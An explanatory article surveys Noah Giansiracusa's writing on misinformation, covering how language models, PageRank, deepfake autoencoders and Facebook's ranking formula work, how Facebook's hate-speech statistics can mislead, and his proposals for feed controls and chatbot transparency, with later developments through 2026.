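# Noah Giansiracusa on algorithms, misinformation and AI hype

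## From algebraic geometry to a book on fake news, up to 2021

Noah Giansiracusa is a mathematician at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, who writes for the general public about the algorithms that decide what people read and watch online. He began with misinformation, which is false or misleading content. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. He published a book on the subject in 2021, and his work on Facebook's statistics, chatbot rules and everyday mathematics came later.

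Giansiracusa's earlier research was in algebraic geometry, the study of systems of polynomial equations and the shapes their solutions form. *Equations of tropical varieties* (2013), which he wrote with Jeffrey Giansiracusa, is about tropical geometry, a variant in which "adding" two numbers means taking the larger and "multiplying" them means taking their ordinary sum. Earlier definitions had described tropical shapes only as sets of points, and the paper gave them explicit equations.

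Giansiracusa's move away from algebraic geometry began with students, according to the Higher Education Digest interview *Noah Giansiracusa, Visiting Scholar, Harvard University*. In the late 2010s many of them were majoring in mathematics in order to do data science. Giansiracusa also turned to data science, then found the algorithms of daily life more absorbing than academic research, partly because companies were reluctant to explain their systems and understanding them took detective work. In spring 2020 Giansiracusa was teaching a first-year seminar on data and society when the first pandemic lockdowns sent the class home. The students wanted to know which news they could trust, so the seminar turned to the role of algorithms in spreading information. Several students shared the material with parents and siblings, which gave Giansiracusa the idea for a book. Giansiracusa (2022) adds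 a professional motive in *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, an article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Mathematicians had already helped policymakers with gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan advantage, and Giansiracusa thought they could do the same for misinformation.

### Predicting the next word

Many of the algorithms Giansiracusa discusses use machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to example data so that it can make predictions about new cases. The function has the form $y = f_w(x_1, \dots, x_p)$, where the $x$'s are the known facts about a case, $y$ is the quantity to predict, and $w$ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the known answers. A separate set of test examples then shows whether the function also predicts well on data not used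 in training. In the simplest version, the function is a weighted sum, $w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p$. A neural network chains many such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between. It usually has far more parameters than inputs, and the parameters are very hard to interpret.

A language model applies this to text. GPT-3, the OpenAI system behind much of the worry about machine-written news in 2020, trained on runs of $n$ words, with the first $n-1$ as the input and the last as the answer. Giansiracusa illustrates this with the sentence "The dog likes to play fetch with me" and $n = 6$. From "The dog likes to play", the model should predict "fetch". The window then moves along one word, so that the model should predict "with" from "dog likes to play fetch", and moves once more for "me". A text of $m$ words yields $m-n+1$ examples. Nobody has to label them by hand, because the last word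 of each run is the answer, and this let OpenAI train on so much writing that all of Wikipedia made up only 0.5% of it.

The model outputs a probability for each possible next word. After "The dog likes to play" it might give "fetch" 50%, "chase" 25% and "rough" 25%. Always taking the most likely word would produce the same continuation every time, so software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The training does not favor truth over falsehood. Giansiracusa typed in a headline about a mathematician solving a famed millennium problem, and GPT-3 produced a smooth report that Andrew Wiles had a new proof of the ABC conjecture, a real conjecture about whole numbers. The report was plausible enough that Giansiracusa searched the web to see if it was true. It was not, and the report was also inconsistent, since it dated the problem to the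 19th century but described it as unsolved for more than 500 years. Giansiracusa had picked this text from several attempts, some of them much less convincing.

### The argument of the 2021 book

Giansiracusa (2021), in *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News*, begins with how online news makes money. Online advertisers mostly pay by the view or the click, so a headline can make money whether or not anyone reads the article. The blog company Gawker tied its writers' pay to pageviews and put a live tally on an office wall, and other blogs soon did much the same. Under that pressure, stories move from small outlets to larger ones. A small blog prints a rumor, a larger one reports that the small one has reported it, and eventually a national paper can safely report the rumor's popularity as news. Two unemployed restaurant workers, Paris Wade and Ben Goldman, ran a site of fake political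 news in 2016 that made more than $40,000 a month at its peak. They got 95% of their traffic from Facebook and studied the figures for each story to see what drew readers.

Giansiracusa sees some hope in subscriptions, because paying readers can cancel when a newspaper misleads them. But paywalls leave poorer readers with whatever news advertising will fund.

Later chapters of *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* (2021) cover the algorithms themselves. According to the publisher's chapter summaries, YouTube's recommendation algorithm has pushed viewers toward conspiracy theories, Google's search and autocomplete tools have shown people falsehoods, and Google's advertising system has paid the sites that publish them. In Bentley University's own article on the book, also titled *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, Mastantuono reports that recommendations account for 70% of the time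 people spend watching YouTube, and that Google delivers more than 30 billion ad impressions a day, far too many to vet by hand. Giansiracusa argues that the companies kept using systems built for engagement (what users do with a post, such as liking, sharing or commenting) after the harm was clear, though he doesn't accuse them of setting out to promote lies. He proposes federal oversight as the remedy.

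Machine learning also helps counter misinformation, through fact-checking tools and the detection of fake accounts. Giansiracusa is much more skeptical of software meant to recognize falsehoods unaided. In a chapter on attempts to train a lie detector on video of people talking, Giansiracusa concludes that this "would create almost as much fake news as it would prevent". Software for detecting machine-written text scores how probable each word is, on the theory that people choose improbable words more often than a language model does. It works reasonably well only if the scoring model closely resembles the one that wrote the text. Because many variants of GPT-3 were in circulation by 2022, Giansiracusa thought the method impractical.

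A third idea was to detect false stories by how they spread, ignoring their content. Giansiracusa calls this "largely quixotic", partly because false alarms are unavoidable. When most stories are true, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more true stories than false ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 stories are false, and that a detector catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 90 false stories and 990 true ones. Patterns of spread are still useful for deciding which suspicious posts human moderators should review first, and some platforms use them that way.

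The book had at least one independent review, Wood's (2022) *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News*, for the Mathematical Association of America. Wood recommended the book and praised the exposition as thorough without being too technical, but also observed that solutions are "a much taller order" than diagnosis and that some of the specifics might not age well. The book contains no formal mathematics, but the *Notices* article includes some and works through several of the same cases.

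### A junk blog at the top of Google

In November 2016, days after the US presidential election, the top Google result for "final election numbers" was a WordPress blog called 70 News. CBS News reported in *Google Serves Up Fake News In Election Results Query* that the blog showed Donald Trump winning the popular vote by 62.9 million to 62.2 million. The actual count at that point had Hillary Clinton ahead by 61 million to 60.3 million.

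Giansiracusa explains the blog's rise through PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A link counts as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page with many votes of its own. That sounds circular, but the circle closes. Give each page $i$ an unknown score $x_i$, and require it to be proportional to the total score of the pages that link to it:

$$x_i = c\sum_j a_{ij}x_j,$$

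where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if page $j$ links to page $i$ and 0 if not. For all pages at once this reads $x = cAx$, which makes the list of scores an eigenvector of the matrix $A$: multiplying by $A$ rescales the list and otherwise leaves it alone. As long as every page can be reached from every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one such list without negative entries, up to scale.

PageRank adds an imaginary reader who wanders the web. At each step the reader follows a random link from the current page with probability $p$, or jumps to any page at all with probability $1-p$. A page's rank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. (Giansiracusa reads the simpler scores above as shares of a random walk too, which is a little loose, since a walker's vote splits evenly among a page's outgoing links and the plain matrix $A$ does no splitting.) For $N$ pages, with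 $L_j$ links leaving page $j$, the ranks satisfy

$$r_i = \frac{1-p}{N} + p\sum_{j \to i}\frac{r_j}{L_j}.$$

One link from a popular site can greatly raise a page's rank. On a web of a million pages with $p = 0.85$, a blog post to which nobody links has a rank of 0.15 divided by a million, or 0.00000015. If a popular site where the reader spends 0.1% of the time then includes the post as one of its 100 outgoing links, the post gains 0.85 × 0.001 / 100, or 0.0000085, which brings it to about 58 times its old rank. Giansiracusa uses this to explain what happened when a popular but low-quality site such as Breitbart linked to an obscure post about the election. Organized disinformation campaigns deliberately produced the same effect by building networks of sites that linked to one another and attracting links from popular far-right outlets.

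It could have happened this way, but whether it did is less clear, because Google keeps its ranking method secret and Giansiracusa doesn't trace the links that 70 News received. "Top link" is also slightly imprecise, since NDTV reported that the blog led a list of news articles underneath Google's own election tallies. At the time, Caulfield (2016), in *Facebook and Twitter Are Probably Making Google a Liar as Well*, suspected instead that attention on Facebook had lifted the story, which had 252,158 shares there against 65,398 for a *New York Times* article on the same question. The two explanations are compatible, since widely shared posts tend to pick up links. But the third top story in Caulfield's comparison, from Heavy.com, had only 202 shares, so shares can't have been all that mattered.

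After 2016, Google relied much more on human judgment. Some 30,000 contract workers rate search results using a 168-page manual, and their ratings serve as training data for machine learning. Google combines the signals from this process with PageRank and direct assessments of news sources. In 2022, Giansiracusa thought the company had not solved the problem but had made "tremendous strides", largely by admitting that a purely mathematical ranking was not enough. He was judging from outside the company, without a before-and-after measurement.

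### True and false stories on Twitter

Giansiracusa relies on a 2018 study in *Science* to explain how stories spread once people have found them. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral examined about 126,000 rumor cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from a single tweet, and one story can start many. Six fact-checking organizations had ruled on the stories, and their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time.

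False stories did better on every measure. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. No true story spread more than ten retweets deep, and false stories reached a depth of 19 nearly ten times faster than true ones reached ten. Popular accounts don't explain the gap, because the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average. After controlling for the original poster's account, a false story was still 70% more likely to be retweeted. Bots don't explain the gap either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues point to novelty, since false stories differed more from what users had recently seen and drew more surprise and disgust in the replies, but they don't claim that novelty causes the retweets.

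Giansiracusa adds what the *Notices* article calls "a crucial caveat" about the study. Most news is never fact-checked because it is obviously true, so the study compared suspicious stories that turned out false with suspicious stories that turned out true. Neither group represents the news in general.

Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, though Giansiracusa doesn't mention their check. They had three undergraduates judge a second sample of 13,240 cascades, which excluded every rumor that a fact-checking organization had investigated, and the results were nearly identical. This mostly answers the concern that fact-checkers pick unusual rumors. The broader concern remains, because a rumor-detection algorithm selected the second sample, and it is unlikely to have included a dull, accurate report on a city budget. The data support the claim that false rumors spread faster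 than true rumors on Twitter, but not the broader claim that "lies spread faster than the truth."

Later work complicates even the safe reading. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) found in about 29,000 conversations that posts with a fact-check drew larger and longer discussions than those without, whatever the verdict. That supports Giansiracusa's point that checked stories are an unusual group. Among fact-checked posts, though, false ones got less discussion than true ones, the reverse of the Twitter pattern. This isn't a failed replication, because discussing a post is different from sharing it and Reddit is built differently from Twitter. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) agrees with the original finding, using Twitter data from Chile's 2019 protests and the pandemic. False content took two hours to reach 3,000 users,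 while true content took six.

### How a face swap works

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or photo that someone has altered or created with machine learning so that it looks or sounds real. Giansiracusa explains the face-swap kind, which puts person A's face on a video of person B, through the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. A bottleneck in the middle of the network keeps this task from being trivial. A color image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 numbers to describe. The encoder has to compress those into, say, 50 numbers, and the decoder has to rebuild the picture from them. The network can do this well only if the 50 numbers capture something about how faces are put together.

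If all the training pictures show one person, the numbers can encode what varies between pictures, such as the angle of the head or how far the mouth is open, rather than hair color or the shape of the face, which hardly change. Giansiracusa warns that the real features are not nearly so recognizable, but the simplification is good enough to understand how the method works.

The trick uses two autoencoders, one trained on pictures of A and one on pictures of B, that share a single encoder. Sharing the encoder makes each number mean the same thing for both faces. With separate encoders, the seventh number might track A's smile but the tilt of B's head, and A's decoder couldn't use B's numbers. Encoding a frame of B and rebuilding it with A's decoder produces A's face with B's expression, looking where B looked. Repeating this for every frame produces the fake video.

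The record of harm up to 2022 was mixed. A month into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender deceived few people, because it was crude and Zelensky disowned it almost immediately. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter exposed a Russian government operation whose fake American accounts used synthetic profile photos. Unlike stolen photos, synthetic ones can't be traced to an original with a reverse image search, but the companies caught the accounts through their pattern of friends, followers and activity. The book also covers the dismissal of genuine videos as deepfakes, a harm that requires no technical skill.

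### The forecast about machine-written fake news

By November 2022, when the *Notices* article appeared, GPT-3 had been out for two years without the flood of fake news that some people had expected. Giansiracusa suggested that "perhaps" the bottleneck had always been writing fake news that goes viral, rather than writing fake news at all, and that going viral "at least so far" took a human touch. Most fake news is low in quality and easy to write by hand. His hedged forecast implies that making text easier to produce should not by itself do much to increase the amount of falsehood that people see.

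The same passage contains two warnings, the first of which weakens the forecast. Troll farms could mass-produce stories and run large experiments to find out what spreads. At GPT-3's price of about a penny for 10,000 words, ten thousand 500-word stories would cost around $5. Someone who can publish on that scale and watch the results has less need of a feel for what goes viral. Wade and Goldman were already testing stories this way in 2016, slowly and by hand. So the bottleneck remains only while such testing is difficult, for instance because platforms remove the accounts used for it. The second warning was that language models would make bots more humanlike, and so better at the fake engagement that gets a ranking algorithm to show a story more widely.

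Refuting the forecast would require evidence that machine-written stories made up a large share of the falsehoods that reached big audiences in the elections since 2022, or that they spread farther than stories written by people. By 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that chatbots can change minds, but that is a separate question. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results concern people who are already in a conversation. An AI system could be excellent at persuading them without being any help in getting a story to spread from one person to the next.

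A bot that can argue with strangers one at a time looks more worrying after Hackenburg and colleagues than it did in 2022, but hidden influence looks weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The small effect may not carry over to comment threads, because a chatbot that people consult about other things differs from a fake person. The bots that Giansiracusa had most in mind also don't need to persuade anybody, since they only have to push a post up the algorithm's ranking with a few thousand fake likes and comments.

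## Facebook's hate speech figures and ranking formula, 2021 to 2022

In the fall of 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked a large collection of the company's internal documents. Some described the points that Facebook's ranking algorithm gave for each kind of reaction, which made it clearer how much a like or a comment can lift a post. Others contained estimates of how much of the platform's hate speech the company was removing, which Giansiracusa discussed in a 2021 article for *Wired*.

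### Two percentages with different denominators

In hearings and transparency reports, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other officials had repeatedly cited a success rate of around 94% for the software that detects hate speech. According to the internal documents, Facebook removed 3–5% of hate speech, and only half a percent in some places. Giansiracusa explains in the *Notices* article that both figures can be true because they are fractions of different totals. The 94% is a proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook's software found before any user reported it. The 3–5% is a removal rate, the share of all hate speech on the platform that Facebook removes.

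Suppose people publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400 of them. Its software found 376 of the 400, and users reported the other 24. The proactive rate is 376/400, or 94%. The removal rate is 400/10,000, or 4%, and 9,600 hateful posts stay up.

The proactive rate can rise while moderation gets worse. If Facebook handles fewer complaints, so that user reports lead to 12 removals instead of 24, the proactive rate goes up to 376/388, or 97%, though Facebook is removing less. According to Gizmodo, employees told *The Wall Street Journal* that Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints, which made its software look better in the public statistics.

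Giansiracusa accuses Facebook of acting deceptively, though not of lying outright. He says it publicized the high percentage and kept the low one secret, even when members of Congress asked directly how well it removed hate speech. Rochefort and Rogoff (2021), in *Cross-checking Facebook*, also call the public and internal figures "not technically contradictory", and see them as part of a long-standing strategy of obfuscation.

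There is good evidence that the figure misled people. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane collects news reports from 2020 that misstated it, including one in Ars Technica that said algorithms caught about 95% of the hate speech on Facebook. Even some coverage of the leak was muddled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described Zuckerberg as testifying that Facebook removes 94% of the hate speech "it finds", which would be a different ratio. Zuckerberg could be careful when talking about hate speech, as in March 2021, when the claim was about "the hate speech that we take down". Zuckerberg was less careful about terrorism in 2018, telling a House committee that Facebook's systems could take down 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content "in our system" before anyone flagged it, a version Kissane calls a lie.

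### How firm the low figure is

Several internal memos also indicate that Facebook removed only a small share of hate speech. One that Kissane quotes says the company was deleting less than 5%, describes this figure as optimistic, and adds that more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%. Another, which Gizmodo dates to September 2019, gives about 2% and says the company was unlikely to exceed 10–20% any time soon without a major change in strategy. For Afghanistan the figure was 0.23%. These are short excerpts, though, and Kissane points out that the leak naturally favors documents that contradict Facebook's public statements.

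Facebook also disputed what the figure measured. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said in a Bloomberg report carried by Daily Maverick that it covered only automatic removals, leaving out posts that Facebook demoted or took down after human review. If so, the 400 removals in the example are too few, and the true removal rate is higher by an unknown amount. The memos suggest otherwise, since they refer to "deleting" and "taking action" without any such limit, but the excerpts are too brief to be sure. Facebook declined to say what share of hate speech it demoted.

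The *Journal* gave a third version of the figure, in which automated systems removed posts that accounted for 3–5% of hate speech *views*. That can differ a lot from 3–5% of the posts, because a few posts get most of the views. It seems safe to say that Facebook left up the great majority of hate speech, but the 4% figure may not be precise.

Part of the reason is a deliberate trade-off. Facebook's software estimates the probability that each post is hate speech and automatically deletes only those above a high threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more hate speech but also delete more innocent posts, including those of people describing or condemning abuse they have received. According to one memo, training software on 100,000 labeled posts and letting it delete at 95% precision (95 of every 100 deletions are correct) would never "make much of a dent".

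### Facebook's reply

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, responded to the leak in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He argued that the company should be judged by a different measure, prevalence, defined as the share of all content views that are of hate speech. He reported that prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. He also reported that the proactive rate had risen from 23.6% to more than 97%, but conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

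Prevalence can fall without any extra removals, because Facebook shows suspect posts to fewer people. If the 9,600 hateful posts left up in the example get 20 views each, they get 192,000 views in total. On a platform with 192 million views, that is a prevalence of 0.1%. If the ranking algorithm then halves the audience of each hateful post, prevalence drops to 0.05%, while the removal rate stays at 4%.

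Giansiracusa accepts much of this, writing in the *Notices* article that Facebook "rightly pointed out" its success in reducing prevalence by ranking suspect posts lower. But that reduction doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, since Facebook could have published the removal rate as well.

Prevalence is the best of the three ratios for judging how much hate speech people see overall, but it is an average over a huge number of views. Fortune (2020) reported an estimate by the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, that hate speech on Facebook could be getting as many as 10 billion views a week. Facebook replied that nobody should use prevalence to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is fair, but then a low prevalence is no reassurance to someone in a group that gets far more than its share of the abuse. The removal rate matters more to someone who wants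 a post targeting them removed. The proactive rate mainly shows how little the removals depend on user reports.

### What changed in January 2025

In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, kept using software to search for illegal content and severe violations but began to rely more on user reports to find lesser ones. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful items on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, compared with 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020. Social Media Today reported that proactive detection of hateful conduct fell 7%.

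Meta set its software to look for less, so a lower proactive rate was to be expected and isn't evidence that the software got worse. The removal rate has probably fallen too, unless people are posting much less hate speech. But Meta now defines hate speech more narrowly, so nobody outside the company can make a like-for-like comparison. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said that prevalence held steady for most kinds of violation, apart from small increases in bullying and graphic violence.

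Meta presented the change as a success because it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The next quarter, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organization, objected that a company that removes less will make fewer wrong removals anyway. If a company goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75 mistakes, it has halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate.

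Precision is the better test, and Meta has begun to publish it. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave around 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. Accuracy therefore seems to have improved, though by less than "75% fewer mistakes" suggests, and the estimates may not cover the same content. In the third-quarter report, Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure divides the same mistakes by a much larger total, but here Meta published both percentages together.

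Prevalence has become harder to compare over time. Meta attributed some of the increases in late 2025 to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would now help measure prevalence. The reports now come out twice a year instead of quarterly, which Meta says fits European reporting dates better. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still covers prevalence, the number of items acted on and the proactive rate, but not the removal rate, which is central to Giansiracusa's complaint.

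### The formula behind the feed

Ranking suspect posts lower is one use of a formula that orders everything in a Facebook feed. For each user and each available post, machine learning predicts the probability that the user will like the post, share it, comment on it and so on. It also predicts the probability that the post breaks a rule. Call these probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_r$. Facebook multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's value:

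$$v = \sum_i w_i q_i.$$

Posts with higher values appear nearer the top. The weights on engagement are positive and the weight on rule-breaking is negative. The weights also vary with factors such as how close the user seems to be to the person posting.

Take two posts. Post A has a 0.30 chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 0.02 chance of an angry reaction. For post B both chances are 0.10. Facebook originally counted an angry reaction as five likes, which gives

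$$v_A = 1(0.30) + 5(0.02) = 0.40, \qquad v_B = 1(0.10) + 5(0.10) = 0.60.$$

B ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like A. Facebook later cut the angry weight to 0, which puts A ahead by 0.30 to 0.10. B ranks higher only when the angry weight is above 2.5.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that much of the coverage made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" also had a weight of five. This is correct, but the effect on divisive posts didn't depend on Facebook's intentions. In the leaked research, toxic posts about civic matters drew twice as many "haha" reactions as hearts, and a third more angry reactions than hearts. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing *The Washington Post*, reports that a Facebook employee had warned about this in advance. When the company set the angry weight to zero, its data scientists found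 that users got less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active. This is better evidence than the correlations, because Facebook changed a weight and observed the results.

Setting the weight for anger to zero leaves the other weights in place. CBS News reported that a comment was worth 15 points, or 30 if it included a photo, video or link. If the user has a 0.05 chance of commenting on B and a 0.01 chance of commenting on A, B again scores higher, 0.85 to 0.45. An internal memo from December 2019 described people "posting ever more outrageous things" to get comments and reactions.

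The real system was also more complicated than the formula. Nieman Lab reports that some posts scored as high as a billion, which no sum of a few probabilities with weights of 5, 15 or 30 could reach, so other factors must have multiplied the result. Facebook could demote a post by halving its score, but a post that scored a billion would still be at the top of a feed with half a billion. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Rosen's case for prevalence relies on demotion, but this kind of demotion did little to the most viral posts.

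### Long chains of reshares

Another leaked idea was to demote posts according to how many reshares separated them from the original. If one person posts a photo, a friend reshares it, and a friend of that friend reshares it again, the last copy has a reshare depth of 2. Facebook's researchers estimated that strongly demoting deep reshares would reduce civic misinformation by about 25% for links and about 50% for photos.

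The estimates fit what the company knew about where the views came from. According to Social Media Today, 38% of the views of link misinformation and 65% of the views of photo misinformation came after two reshares, compared with about 20% for content from Facebook Pages. Demotion would therefore have removed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the views it targeted.

Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a one-month test of this and two related changes in countries at risk of violence. The team preferred such changes because they don't require judging what a post says, so they also work where Facebook has few fact-checkers and weak software. A colleague who asked whether the supporting data came only from the United States was told that Facebook had already used the method in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall. Kissane writes that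 in Myanmar the method cut viral inflammatory content by 25% and photo misinformation by almost half, and that Facebook dropped it there after the election.

### Letting users set the weights

Giansiracusa proposed two remedies in 2022. The first, in an opinion article for *The Boston Globe*, was for Facebook to build a control panel where users could see and adjust the weights. Someone tired of political arguments with strangers could turn down the weights on long comments and angry reactions. Someone whose community gets a lot of abuse could make the weight on rule-breaking more negative. For example, if post B, with its value of 0.60, also has a 0.05 chance of being hate speech, a weight of −2 on that chance lowers B's value to 0.50, still ahead of A's 0.40. A weight of −10 lowers it to 0.10.

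The other remedy was an act of Congress requiring large platforms to let users switch off the data sources their ranking algorithms use, such as demographics or search history. In an interview for The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022), Giansiracusa suggested presets such as "news junkie" and "friends and family" for people who don't want to adjust every setting. He called the plan a compromise with Facebook because the feed would still rank posts by engagement, whereas Haugen wanted a chronological one.

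Giansiracusa also said it would be "amazingly simple to implement". That is convincing for the weights, which are only used in a sum at the last step. Switching off data is harder because the models are built to use those inputs, and the remaining data can reveal much of the same information. For example, the pages people follow reveal a good deal about their age and politics even when demographic data is switched off.

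Leaving the choice to users avoids two problems with regulating amplification directly, the first of which is legal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. A law against boosting misinformation would conflict with that protection. A law that gives users a switch, regardless of what posts contain, should be easier to defend, though companies could still object to the government designing their product. The Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

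The other problem is that measuring amplification requires a baseline. If a post gets 1,000 views in the ranked feed, but would have got 500 in a chronological feed and 2,000 in a feed that puts close friends first, the algorithm has doubled its audience by the first baseline and halved it by the second. No baseline is neutral, since even a chronological feed favors people who post constantly. Giansiracusa acknowledges that misinformation also has no widely accepted definition, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of it a platform carries.

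The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This resembles turning off all of Giansiracusa's switches at once, but the law doesn't give users a separate switch for each source of data or any control over the weights.

It is unclear whether such options would do much good, and Giansiracusa said in the interview that he didn't know what would happen "at an aggregate, global scale". Experiments since then have had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta during the 2020 US election, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the apps and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. When the researchers instead removed reshared posts from Facebook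 feeds for three months, people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, and their political attitudes again stayed about the same. So the leaked estimates were probably right that limiting reshares reduces exposure to misinformation.

Ranking posts by their content may do more. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts hostile to democracy or to the other party up or down in volunteers' feeds on X. After ten days, this shifted the volunteers' feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the weights on Giansiracusa's control panel can't single out hostile posts, because they apply to kinds of reaction, such as long comments, which may be friendly.

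The controls Meta has since introduced work by topic. In December 2025 Instagram began showing users the topics it infers they like in its short-video feed and letting them ask for more or less of each, but users still can't see the ranking weights.

The effect of any control of this kind also depends on who chooses to use it. The Annenberg School for Communication describes research on the 2020 election which found that about 1% of Facebook users accounted for most reshares of misinformation, which reached millions of others. Those millions could use a control panel to see fewer such posts, but the 1% would have little reason to use it, except perhaps to see more of them.

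## Chatbot rules, AI hype and catastrophic risk, from 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as the *Notices* article. Within months, governments were discussing how to regulate such systems. Giansiracusa (2023) proposed three legal duties for chatbot makers in *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, published in Scientific American on March 17, 2023. Companies would have to publish the text they train on, publish the guidelines they give to the people who rate a chatbot's answers, and watermark the chatbot's output with a hidden statistical pattern that lets software identify the source.

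Giansiracusa thought there was wide agreement that AI needed regulating, but little agreement on what the rules should be. Mira Murati, who led the team behind ChatGPT, had said that governments should be involved, without suggesting how. Elon Musk had asked for "some kind of, like, regulatory authority or something".

The first two duties cover two stages of training. A model first learns to predict words from a huge body of text, and then human evaluators score its answers on qualities such as accuracy and relevance. Giansiracusa compares disclosing both stages to listing the ingredients on food. Unlike the control panel he had proposed for Facebook, disclosure wouldn't let users change anything, but they could choose a different chatbot.

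### Publishing the training text

Giansiracusa supports the first duty because a model imitates the style of its training text. A chatbot trained on Reddit posts will talk like a Reddit user. If people knew the sources, public pressure might dissuade companies from training on conspiracy sites.

Publishing the text itself raises two problems that the essay doesn't discuss. Much of it is under copyright, so a company that posted it all online would be distributing other people's books. There is also far too much for anyone to read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take someone more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

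The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks most companies to name their large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. This would reveal heavy use of a big conspiracy site but could easily miss a small one.

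A California law, AB 2013, has required developers to describe their training datasets since January 1, 2026. The descriptions must cover details such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers need only provide a "high-level summary" and don't have to list domains. Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

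Giansiracusa wanted to inform consumers, whereas the European rule is largely meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over roughly half a million books downloaded from pirate libraries. A company facing such liability has good reason to keep its sources vague, which supports Giansiracusa's case for requiring disclosure. The liability also casts doubt on his claim that the measures "would not slow down AI progress", because a company that had to name its sources might have to pay for some of them or do without.

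A developer can publish its training data in full if it plans to do so. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the training data for its OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in the data matching a model's answers. For Giansiracusa's purpose, a search tool like this is probably more useful than the raw text or a summary.

### Publishing the evaluators' guidelines

One of ChatGPT's engineers had summed up the second stage as aiming for helpful, truthful and nontoxic answers. Giansiracusa suspected that the evaluators, some of them low-wage contract workers in Kenya, had received more detailed instructions, and noted that no law required OpenAI to disclose them. He didn't mention that a month earlier OpenAI had published a short extract from its instructions, mainly on political and controversial topics.

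Companies have since gone much further without being legally required to. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and said it planned to use the document to guide researchers and data labelers. That is close to what Giansiracusa asked for. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023 and a much longer "constitution" in January 2026. But a company can stop publishing a voluntary document at any time, and outsiders can't easily tell how closely the training follows it.

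Training methods have also changed. Anthropic has an AI model do some of the scoring by comparing answers with written principles, so a law about instructions to *human* evaluators could miss much of what shapes Claude. Many developers now also train models extensively on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. This stage accounts for much of the recent improvement in reasoning, but the essay's two-part ingredient list would leave it out.

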